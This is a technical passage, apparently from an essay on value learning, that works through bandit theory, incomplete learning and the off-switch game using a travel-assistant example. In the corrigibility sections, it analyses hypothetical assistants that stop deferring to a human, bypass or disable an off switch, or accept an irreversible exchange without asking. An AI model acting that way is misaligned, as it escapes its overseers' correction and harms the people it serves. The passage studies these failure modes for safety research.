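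An assistant that maximises expected reward values the sleeper at about 0.2, so it books the flight every week and learns nothing. A common way to make a learner try other things is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. In each round, the assistant

1. draws one objective at random from its posterior,
2. takes the action that is best under that objective, and
3. updates the posterior on the result.

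In the example, this assistant books the sleeper only when it draws the true objective, which happens with probability w, or one in a million, each week. Nora's ratings of the flight don't change the posterior, so this probability stays the same and the average wait is a million weeks. Yet the true objective is only 13.8 nats behind. If her ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, each sleeper trip provides at least 0.72 nats on average against every rival, so about 20 trips would be enough to close the gap if she booked them herself.

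Zhang proves that with N equally likely objectives, the expected regret after T rounds is at least 0.5T(1 − 1/N)^T. Regret is the reward lost compared with always acting on the true objective. With a million objectives and a million rounds, the bound is about 184,000, compared with a loss of 500,000 from never booking the sleeper.

### How regret depends on the prior

The sleeper example is deliberately awkward. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out the worst case exactly for a small problem with two actions and two hypotheses about their rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. If p is the prior of the true hypothesis, the worst-case regret over T rounds grows like

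- √(T/p) when p is small, and
- √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

Both cases have proven lower bounds that match the upper bounds. The upper bounds require the extra assumption that no single observation can change the odds by more than a fixed factor.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one action succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the rival, and the other succeeds half the time under both. Only the first action provides evidence, about 8Δ² nats each time, and at the start the learner takes it in only a fraction p of rounds. The true hypothesis therefore needs on the order of 1/(pΔ²) rounds to catch up with the rival. Each round adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/(pΔ). The regret also can't exceed ΔT over T rounds. It is largest when these two figures are equal, at Δ = 1/√(pT), which gives a regret of √(T/p).

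For T = 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, √(T/p) is 100,000 with a prior of 1% and ten million with a prior of 10⁻⁶, so the smaller prior multiplies the regret by 100. If the learner were only watching, the smaller prior would add 9.2 nats to the deficit, which would take about 20 more choices to make up against the distant rival of the earlier examples.

Liu and Li's proofs use a property of Bayesian updating. If the posterior probability of the truth is now 1/k, its reciprocal has an expected value of exactly k after the next observation, whichever action the learner takes. The posterior therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. This limits how far bad luck can lower the posterior, and most of the damage in the poor-prior case comes from waiting.

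The lower bounds extend to any countable set of hypotheses, but only as worst-case bounds. Liu and Li note that when hypotheses share structure, a uniform prior can give the true hypothesis exponentially small mass without causing high regret. If half of the million objectives in the sleeper example had favoured the sleeper, Thompson sampling would probably have booked it within a couple of weeks. So for a learner that must act to get its evidence, w can matter less than the total mass of the objectives that would lead it to try something informative.

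Regret also looks much better when averaged over the prior. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) shows that the regret of Thompson sampling, averaged over the hypotheses in proportion to their priors, is at most 14√(TK) for K actions over T rounds. With two actions and a million rounds, that is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round, whatever the prior. This is reassuring for a company whose prior matches its customers, because an objective with a prior of 10⁻⁶ would then be right for one customer in a million. But the bound doesn't help that customer, and it doesn't help if the designers gave an objective a low prior only because they hadn't thought much about it.

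### Adding optimism

Zhang's remedy is to favour hypotheses under which a high reward is possible. In Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, the learner updates on the evidence as before, but in each round it also multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by

e^(λ × best reward available under that hypothesis)

where λ is a small positive number. In the sleeper example, the best available reward is 1 under the true objective and 0.5 under every other, since the others favour the flight. The odds of the true objective therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.5λ) each week, even if the assistant has only ever booked flights.

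With λ = 0.001, this bonus would make up 13.8 nats in about 27,600 weeks. The assistant would typically draw the true objective for the first time after about 12,000 weeks, compared with a million without the bonus. If the prior were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the bonus would take only twice as long to make up the difference, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would take a trillion weeks on average to draw the true objective for the first time.

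Zhang proves that this works in general. For N equally likely hypotheses, K actions and a well-chosen λ, the expected regret is at most

4√((K + 2)T ln N)

With two actions, a million hypotheses and a million rounds, the limit on regret is about 29,700, far below the 184,000 that ordinary Thompson sampling is sure to lose in the example. Under a uniform prior, ln N equals ln(1/w), so the limit again depends on w through ln(1/w). Adding the bonus also reduced average regret in a simulation with 100 unknown parameters.

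However, the bonus isn't evidence, so a learner that uses it no longer follows Bayes' rule. It will also favour false hypotheses that predict high rewards, until observed rewards contradict them. This adds a term to Zhang's bound. With λ = 0.001, that term is about 16,000 over a million rounds, even if the true hypothesis started with nearly all the prior mass. Choosing the best λ also requires knowing T in advance.

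A more serious limitation for value learning is that the basic theorem assumes each round's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that an action doesn't damage later rounds. Trying a sleeper train because Nora might love it is a reasonable experiment, but selling her house for the same reason is not, since the harm could be large and lasting.

### When a question isn't worth its cost

The assistant could simply ask Nora whether she likes sleepers. Suppose its current plan is the best one under every objective except the true one. A question costs c in time and annoyance, and the answer shows for certain whether the true objective is hers. If it is, changing the plan gains D. At a probability of p, the question is worth pD − c, so an assistant that maximises expected reward asks only if

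p > c/D

For example, if asking the question reduces utility by 1 and ignoring the true objective reduces it by 10,000, the threshold is 10⁻⁴. With a prior of 10⁻⁶, the assistant doesn't ask. Without an answer, its probability stays at 10⁻⁶, so it never asks and behaves exactly as if the prior were zero. The true objective is effectively excluded forever, even though one question would settle the matter.

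| Prior of the true objective | Choices to reach even odds by watching | Loss needed before the assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 times the cost of asking |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30 | A million times |
| 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 2,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰ times |

The middle column, for the distant rival, grows with the logarithm of 1/w, and the last grows with 1/w itself.

Planning ahead lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. In the sleeper example, suppose one trip settles the question, and a trip under a false objective is worth 0.2 on average. Trying the sleeper would lose about 0.3 if one of the false objectives were correct, and gain 0.5 a week forever if the true one were. If the assistant discounts each week's reward by a factor γ, the total gain is 0.5/(1 − γ), so trying the sleeper is worthwhile only if p, the prior on the true objective, is above about 0.6(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, that is 0.06%. A prior of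 10⁻⁶ would require a planning horizon of about 600,000 weeks, or more than 11,000 years. With a fixed end date, the reason to try the sleeper weakens as the date approaches, so an assistant that has no reason to try it at the start will never have one unless evidence arrives from elsewhere.

Noisy answers raise the threshold. Suppose Nora's answers are right 80% of the time, so each one changes the odds by a factor of 4. No single answer can lift a prior of 10⁻⁶ high enough to change the plan in the example above, so an assistant that values questions one at a time gives each a value of exactly zero. It wouldn't ask if asking had even a slight downside. To find the first question worth asking, it has to evaluate a series of questions together.

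Evidence that the learner gets without asking helps. In the example with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the true objective needs only 4.6 nats to reach it, and ten of Nora's own choices would typically provide that much against the distant rival. It also helps to ask about many objectives at once. "Is there anything else I should know about this trip?" is worth asking if the sum of pD over all the objectives that the answer could reveal is more than c. Ten thousand objectives with a prior of 10⁻⁶ each have a combined prior of 1%, although none of them would justify a question of its own.

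### Learning that stops for good

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, using the example of a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. In Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, the seller learns about a price only by charging it. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes the main result, which is that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the truth about demand. This is called incomplete learning. By the time the seller stops experimenting, it expects more experiments to cost more than they would earn, so stopping is reasonable given its beliefs.

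Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, give a version small enough to solve by hand. A seller meets two customers, one after the other. Some unknown share of customers would pay 1, and the rest would pay only some lower amount. Everyone accepts the lower price, so charging it reveals nothing. If the seller thinks every possible share is equally likely, the results are as follows:

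- If the lower amount is below 0.50, the seller starts by charging 1 because that earns more immediately.
- If it is between 0.50 and 0.556, the seller still starts with 1, and accepts a lower expected income from the first customer in return for information.
- If it is above 0.556, the seller charges the lower amount both times and learns nothing.

Loginova and Taylor are mainly concerned with a repeat customer who turns down a high price to look poor. Nora has no such reason to mislead an assistant that shares her objective, but she might have one if the airline ran the assistant.

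A better prior makes incomplete learning less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the true objective starts at 10%, the assistant stops asking once its probability falls below 1%, and each answer is right 80% of the time. Two more wrong answers than right ones take the probability to 0.7%, and the chance of this ever happening is 1 in 16. An assistant that was only watching would recover from the same bad luck because it would keep receiving evidence, but this one has stopped asking for it.

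Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to more general problems of the same kind. But *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) warns against applying it too widely, because it depends on discounting. Kelly (1981) proved that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning. This fits the threshold c/D, because without discounting a permanent improvement eventually outweighs any fixed cost.

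Learning can stop even when the truth has most of the prior mass. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so whether the customer buys at that price is no evidence for either. A seller who puts two-thirds of the probability on the second formula, and maximises the expected income from the next customer, will charge exactly 1, learn nothing, and keep charging 1 forever. If the second formula is right, the best price is 1.33, and the seller permanently loses about 6% of the income available at that price.

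Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who avoids prices at which the two formulas nearly agree learns which one is correct exponentially fast. Two versions of the short-sighted policy modified in this way keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. An assistant could do the same by occasionally choosing the more informative of two trips that it considers almost equally good.

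Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identify exactly when a learner that never experiments fails, for any finite set of possible reward functions. They call a false reward function a decoy if the action with the highest reward under it is not truly the best, but its prediction of that action's reward is correct. Taking that action therefore never reveals that the decoy is false. In the sleeper example, every false objective is a decoy, because the flight has the highest value under each one, and that value, 0.5, is correct.

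If there is a decoy, the learner has a positive chance of getting stuck on it forever, at least when it starts with one trial of each action, though the proven chance can be tiny. If there is no decoy, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically with time. The learner in these theorems uses no prior and picks the reward function that best fits the data, but *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) finds similar failures among Bayesian agents who always take the action that looks best, even when the rewards follow their prior.

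Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are common in most of the standard problems they examine. The main exception is when circumstances vary a lot and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This is encouraging for the travel assistant, because Nora's changing destinations and dates would lead it to try many kinds of trip without deliberate exploration. An assistant that books the same commute every week would not get that variety.

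### Priors that punish experiments

An assistant may also avoid an experiment because it wrongly expects a bad result. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They show that for almost any fixed policy, AIXI can be given a prior that makes it follow that policy, even though the prior gives positive mass to every computable environment, including the true one.

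The construction adds one hypothesis to an ordinary prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but any departure leads to "hell", a reward of zero forever. If the policy is "always book the cheapest flight", the extra hypothesis might be that Nora will never travel again if the assistant books anything else.

Let the odds of the hell hypothesis against the ordinary prior be 1 to ε, where rewards run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01, the hell hypothesis has about 99% of the probability. The argument then takes three steps:

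1. While the agent follows the policy, both sides make the same predictions, so the odds stay at 1 to ε.
2. Departing from the policy earns nothing if the hell hypothesis is right, and at most 1 if it is wrong. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. The agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the agent abandons the policy only if it expects less than 1% of the best possible reward. Cheap flights that Nora finds merely unpleasant would never lower its expected reward that far.

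The prior here satisfies Cromwell's rule, since it gives the true environment nonzero probability, and the learner predicts very well. Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction, where switching from one universal prior to another changes the number of errors by at most a constant. They show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI's actions. The prior in their proof is artificial, but a milder version could easily arise by accident. If designers train an assistant to treat unfamiliar actions as probably disastrous, and it avoids them all, it will never collect evidence that some are fine.

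Thompson sampling does escape. With ε = 0.01, it draws from the ordinary part of the prior about one time in a hundred, and then tries something else if the drawn objective or environment favours it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this for a variant that follows each draw for many steps before drawing again. If the true environment has any positive prior mass, the expected gap between the value of what the agent does and the best it could do from then on shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no rate, so its guarantee is the same for a prior of 10% as for one of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

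### Actions that cannot be undone

If hell is real and the agent falls into it, the agent still meets the theorem's standard for success, because every later action is worth zero and no other choice would do better "from then on". No learning method can rule out such mistakes. If one of two unmarked doors leads to permanent ruin, no method can guarantee that the agent picks the other. To limit total regret, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and they call this assumption unavoidable.

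Irreversible actions also undo much of the benefit of evidence that arrives without the learner acting. Suppose Nora owns a lifetime rail pass that the railway no longer sells, and an airline offers to exchange it for flight credit. The exchange gains 1 under the assistant's leading objectives but loses 1,000 under the true objective. With a prior of 10⁻⁶ on the true objective, the expected loss is 0.001, so the assistant accepts at once.

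It would have refused if the true objective's probability had been above about 0.1%. Watching 15 more of Nora's choices would typically have raised it that far against the distant rival, and after about 30 the odds would have been even. But the assistant can't count on this, because by its own estimate there is only one chance in a million that those choices would point to the true objective. The most it would pay to wait, even for perfect information, is

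p × loss = 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 0.001

If the airline's offer loses more than 0.1% of its value while the assistant watches, the assistant won't wait. A modest amount of evidence would be enough to support the true objective, but the value of waiting for that evidence falls in proportion to the objective's prior, w. In a decision like this one, an assistant that gives the true objective a low prior therefore makes the same choice as one that excludes it.

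Thompson sampling isn't a safe alternative, because it ignores the size of the stakes. Suppose an objective with a probability of 0.1% favours the exchange, and all the others count it as a disaster. An assistant that maximises expected reward would refuse. With Thompson sampling, the assistant has a 0.1% chance of accepting on each draw, and about a 63% chance of accepting at least once in a thousand draws if the offer stays open and no evidence changes the posterior. Experimenting with low-probability objectives can be useful, but it is reckless when the assistant can't reverse the results.

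The designers could require Nora's approval for anything irreversible, or use a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst case. Either would protect the pass without raising the prior, but would change how the assistant acts on its beliefs.

### Probability and scale

In these calculations, the probability of an objective always appears multiplied by how much is at stake under it. This follows from the formula for expected reward:

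expected reward of an action = sum over objectives of (probability × reward under that objective)

Multiplying all of one objective's rewards by 1,000 has the same effect on the ranking of actions as multiplying its odds against the others by 1,000. An objective with a prior of 10⁻⁶ and rewards in the millions can influence a decision as much as a nearly certain one with rewards of around 1. A designer who reports w without saying how the rewards are scaled therefore omits information that matters just as much for a decision.

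The scale often depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the assistant assigns 90% probability to Nora caring only about cost and 10% to her caring only about emissions. The flight costs €30 less than the train but emits 180 kg more carbon dioxide. The table compares three ways of putting the two objectives on one scale.

| Scale | Expected gain from the flight | Expected gain from the train | Booking |
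|---|---|---|---|
| One point per euro or kilogram | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.1 × 180 = 18 | Flight |
| From 0 to 1 across the two trips on offer | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Flight |
| From 0 to 1 across all trips, which cost up to €3,000 and emit up to 1,000 kg | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 | Train |

The second and third scales differ by a factor of 18 in how much weight they give emissions relative to cost, even though both run from 0 to 1 and seem fair. Switching between them has as large an effect as moving the prior on emissions from 10% to 67%.

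We can't tell from Nora's behaviour which scale is right. She has only one true objective, so none of her choices compares the stakes for her with the stakes for a different Nora who cared about something else. The noisy-choice model does imply a scale, since a difference of 1 always means she picks the better option 73% of the time, but that scale measures how consistently she chooses. People can be very consistent about trivial things, such as which seat they like, and hesitate over important ones.

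Liu and Li, Zhang, and Leike and Hutter all assume true rewards between 0 and 1. On this scale, an objective with a prior of 10⁻⁶ can shift the comparison between two actions by at most 10⁻⁶, so it matters only when the actions are nearly tied on the other objectives. The limit keeps improbable objectives from dominating decisions, but it also leaves the true objective with little influence if its prior is tiny. Without any limit, an objective with a prior of 10⁻¹² could determine every decision if it assigned the actions rewards that differed by 10¹⁵.

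Methods differ in how sensitive they are to the scale of an objective's rewards. Thompson sampling chooses an objective by probability alone, so once the posterior is fixed, multiplying that objective's rewards by ten doesn't change its chance of being chosen. Zhang's bonus is much more sensitive because the reward appears in an exponent. The same change would make the objective's bonus grow ten times as fast in nats, which is why Zhang's method caps the reward that counts towards the bonus.

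An assistant that only watches can overcome an error in scale more easily than one that has to ask. Suppose the designers make the true objective's rewards a thousand times too small compared with the others, without changing the predictions about Nora's choices. The assistant that only watches needs another 6.9 nats of evidence to make up for this, or about 15 more choices against the distant rival. For the one that has to ask, D is a thousand times smaller, so the true objective needs a thousand times as much prior mass before the assistant will ask her.

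## Assistance games when the prior is diffuse or lopsided

Nora can answer the assistant's questions, stop it before it makes a mistake, or choose her actions to show it what she wants. How well this makes up for a bad prior depends on whether the prior is diffuse or lopsided. A diffuse prior spreads its mass over so many objectives that each gets almost none, while a lopsided prior puts most of its mass on a few wrong objectives.

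### When the assistant lets Nora stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action of uncertain value to a human. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Taking the action at once represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

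Suppose Nora's assistant is about to enrol her in an airline's loyalty scheme. Enrolling is worth −1 to her under some objectives, whose total probability w is less than one half, and +1 under the rest. If the assistant asks her first, she gives the wrong answer with probability ε.

| Option | Average value if enrolling is good | Average value if it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
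| Enrol her without asking | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2w |
| Ask first | 1 − ε | −ε | 1 − w − ε |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than enrolling her at once if 1 − w − ε is greater than 1 − 2w, which simplifies to

w > ε

The assistant therefore defers exactly when harm is more probable than a wrong answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the expected values for any beliefs and error rates. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the original game to two yes-or-no uncertainties: whether the action is better than stopping and whether the human is rational.

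If Nora never makes mistakes, any positive w is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability to both benefit and harm. The designers then only need to follow Cromwell's rule. But if Nora errs 1% of the time, the assistant behaves the same way with a w of 0.5% as with a w of zero.

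If harm would cost L instead of 1, the condition becomes

w/(1 − w) × L > ε/(1 − ε)

With an error rate of 1% and a w of 10⁻⁶, the harm has to be about 10,000 times as large as the benefit before the assistant asks. A refusal from Nora multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 here, and the assistant defers only if a refusal would change its mind. In Carey's shutdown game, no refusal could change the faulty system's decision, because it assigned harm a probability of zero.

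A diffuse prior causes little trouble here, because w is the total mass of all objectives under which the action is harmful. If there are 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely objectives and enrolling is harmful under 5% of them, w is 5% and the assistant asks, without needing to know why Nora might object. A lopsided prior is dangerous because nearly all its mass is on objectives under which the action is fine.

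Wrong refusals do much more than wrong approvals to discourage the assistant from deferring to Nora. By the formula of Wängberg and colleagues, if she wrongly refuses 0.1% of good proposals and wrongly approves 20% of harmful ones, the assistant asks whenever w is above about 0.12%. With the two rates swapped, it asks only if w is above 17%.

People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Under the noisy-choice model of the earlier sections, Nora's error rate for an action worth +d or −d is 1/(1 + e^d), which is 27% if d is 1 and 0.005% if d is 10. A prior of 10⁻⁶ on harm is therefore enough once d reaches about 14. That is more encouraging than the factor of 10,000 above, but it assumes that Nora almost never misreads an important question. At the opposite extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler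 it is taking to preschool.

Designers could try to make an assistant defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

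### Neth's objections

The theorem about perfectly rational humans depends on strong assumptions. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how deference can fail without them, using a hotel booking example adapted from Russell. The assistant's prior over the booking's value to the user is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If the user gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

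The condition with L gives the same figure. The odds of harm are 1 to 9, and the average harm of 5 is a ninth of the average gain of 45, so asking is worthwhile only if the odds of a misleading answer are below 1 to 81. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough prior will end deference. Assuming no misleading answers is unrealistic, because they can come from a noisy channel, lying or self-deception.

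An assistant that is willing to learn won't necessarily defer to the user either. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant in the hotel example would lose nothing by hearing the user's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever the answer was.

Some machines might not even accept free information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but only for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that an advanced system would probably assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Such a system can rationally refuse free information. The same can happen with decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, because they also give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence.

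Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't remove the problem it was meant to solve. Deference was supposed to protect people when designers failed to specify the right reward function, but whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify. This objection is convincing against the claim of a guarantee, but weaker against deference as a partial safeguard, because designers then only have to give enough prior mass to "this action is harmful", which is easier than giving enough to Nora's exact objective.

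They could also have Nora confirm her refusals. If her errors are independent and the assistant stops only after she refuses twice, w needs to be only about 0.01% at an error rate of 1%. Four refusals are enough for a w of 10⁻⁶. But if Nora has misunderstood the question, she will probably repeat the same mistake. The query threshold from the previous section still applies, however reliable her answers become.

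The assistant can make Nora look unreliable by forcing her to choose between options she can't compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that people in this position will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. An assistant that mistakes this for error will set ε too high and defer too rarely. Letting Nora answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem.

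An assistant can also stop deferring because it has learned too much. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. An uncertain machine has a reason to learn all it can by observing people, but once it has done so, it has no further reason to defer to them. If w starts at 10% and Nora errs 1% of the time, only 2.4 nats of evidence that the action is harmless will take w below the threshold. Nora loses nothing if the evidence is right. But if the human model is wrong or the true objective is missing, the assistant can become just as confident about a harmful action, and her refusals will no longer stop it.

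These calculations also assume that Nora knows the assistant's prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human communicates preferences for the robot to learn from, makes the same assumption and concedes that it is unlikely to hold in practice. If Nora doesn't know the prior, she can't predict whether the assistant will ask her.

### A prior that no move can correct

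Value learning can fail under a lopsided prior even when the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with a game in which a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The structure has two stacked blocks and needs two more. The human wants a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. The robot considers it possible that the human instead wants a tall shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top. The human moves next, and then the robot places the last block.

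A literal learner assumes that the human builds as if working alone. Someone who wanted the low shape would always place a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could place the two blocks in either order, and so would start with the side half the time. Let b be the prior of the low shape, which is the true goal. After the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape is

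b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is an upper bound on the robot's belief, because it is calculated for a human who never errs. The robot completes whichever shape it considers more probable, so it builds the low shape only if 2b/(1 + b) is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3.

With a prior of 20%, for example, the robot builds the wrong structure whatever the human does. Its belief rises only to 33%, and it puts the last block on top. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot takes that as proof of the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side.

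The side move doubles the odds of the low shape, which is 0.69 nats of evidence, and the robot has to act before it gets any more. A goal with a 30% prior starts 0.85 nats behind, so over this very short horizon the true goal is effectively excluded even though its prior is quite high.

The most that one move can raise the odds of the true goal depends on how many good moves each goal allows. If the true goal allows k equally good moves, and the rival allows those and others, m in total, a move that suits both multiplies the odds by m/k. If the true goal allows one good move and the rival allows ten, any prior above 1/11 on the true goal would be enough to make it the more likely of the two after one move.

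### Signalling on purpose

The side move is weak evidence because a human who wanted the tall shape might also make it. It would be conclusive if such a human always placed the top block first. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how this convention can arise by reasoning through four players, each responding to the one before:

1. A human who ignores the robot builds as if alone.
2. A literal robot expects that human, and replies somewhat randomly but favours better replies.
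3. A teaching human predicts how the literal robot will reply to each move and chooses the move with the better expected result.
4. A robot that expects teaching interprets each move as a signal.

If the teaching human wants the tall shape, placing the top block first is slightly better, because it makes the literal robot certain of that goal, while placing the side block first leaves some doubt. If the teaching human wants the low shape, the side block is better. Each move therefore now indicates only one goal. After a side move, the fourth player becomes certain of the low shape from any positive prior and places the last block correctly. Signalling doesn't interfere with building, because each signalling move is also a correct building move.

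This result holds in the limit where the human always chooses the better move, however small its advantage. That is a demanding assumption, because the advantage shrinks with the prior. In one of the paper's settings, with a prior of 10% on the low shape, a human who wants the tall shape gains only 0.20 by placing the top block first, out of a possible reward of 2. With a prior of 0.1%, the gain is 0.0017.

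The table shows how rational the human has to be for the robot's belief in the low shape to exceed one half. Rationality is a number β that multiplies reward differences in the noisy-choice model, so Nora's choices in the earlier examples have β = 1.

| Prior of the low shape | Literal robot's highest belief | β needed if the human works out the signal | β needed if both already use the convention |
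|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 270 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 4,100 | 3.5 |

The third column grows a little faster than 1/b, so a low prior makes the task much harder for a human who has to work out the signal from scratch. The last column grows only with the logarithm of 1/b. Once the robot follows the convention, a human who sends the wrong signal loses the full 2 points, so even a fairly careless person will usually avoid it. Teaching users a convention, or letting them learn it through practice, is therefore much more realistic than expecting them to derive one.

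A robot that expects signals can also do worse than a literal one if the human isn't sending any. Suppose 10% of users want the low shape, in line with the prior, and nobody signals. Half of those who want the tall shape happen to place the side block first, and the robot misreads them. It fails 45% of users, whereas a literal robot fails only the 10% who want the low shape. Expecting signals is better only if at least 78% of users send them.

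*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges that earlier researchers raised this concern, and replies that interpreting moves as signals gives the human more control over the result even if the model of the human is inaccurate. That is true for users who know about the convention, but those who don't can steer the robot by accident. The robot could instead estimate how many people signal, but then the true goal would again need a minimum prior. For example, if 99% of users signal, that minimum is about 0.5%.

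A robot can also seek clearer evidence without relying on deliberate signals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes steering people towards situations where different goals call for different immediate actions. Nora's assistant could do this by showing her a diesel train and an electric one side by side. Like signalling, this can only distinguish between goals the robot already considers.

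A single move can distinguish at most as many goals as there are moves to choose from. With 20,000 possible moves, singling out one goal among 10⁴⁰⁰ takes at least 93 moves in sequence, even if the human signals perfectly.

### Helping with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Those figures come from *AssistanceZero*, which shows that an assistant can be useful long before it has identified the exact goal. In its environment, based on the computer game Minecraft, a human builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location contains one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the design of the house. The human and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

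The designs come from a dataset of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. The researchers trained the assistant on some of these houses and tested it on others, so every test goal was new to it.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed, probably because the reward was too noisy. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and encouraging correct placements helped a little.

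The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, with a neural network that predicts the human's next action and the block type at each location. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The table shows results with a simulated human, averaged over 1,000 games on test houses.

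| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant's performance also depended on the human model used to train it. The researchers compared eight models, some of them trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Those that assumed near-optimal building predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of real players with planning. An assistant trained with it reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179, while one trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced them only to 241.

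Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as by removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two wrong ones.

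The tiny prior mass of each exact house did little harm because the assistant never had to identify a whole house. It predicts the probability of each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each probability is the sum of the probabilities of all houses with that block in that place, so it can be large even if every individual house is extremely improbable.

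For example, suppose the assistant is 95% sure of each of 100 blocks, and that its errors are independent. It has only a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 right, but placing them earns 90 points on average. The immediate reward for placing a block is positive on average whenever the block is more likely to be right than wrong.

The houses also have a lot of structure. Once a player has built part of a wall, the assistant can make a good guess about the rest, so each action provides evidence about many locations. The network learned these regularities by training on real houses. A prior limited to the training houses would have excluded every test house, but the network gives some probability to every block type at every location. Mistakes also do little harm, because a player can remove a wrong block with one action.

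These results are strong evidence that an assistant can help even when its prior is diffuse. They provide little evidence about objectives of a kind that the designers left out, because the test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, and every goal was an arrangement of blocks in the same grid. Suppose a player enjoys placing the windows and wants the assistant to leave them alone. That preference has zero prior mass because no arrangement of blocks can express it, so the assistant would fill in the windows and count each one as a success. An upside-down house would be a different test, because the network would give it a very low but positive probability, and the player could correct the assistant block by block.

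### Learning to cooperate without a prior

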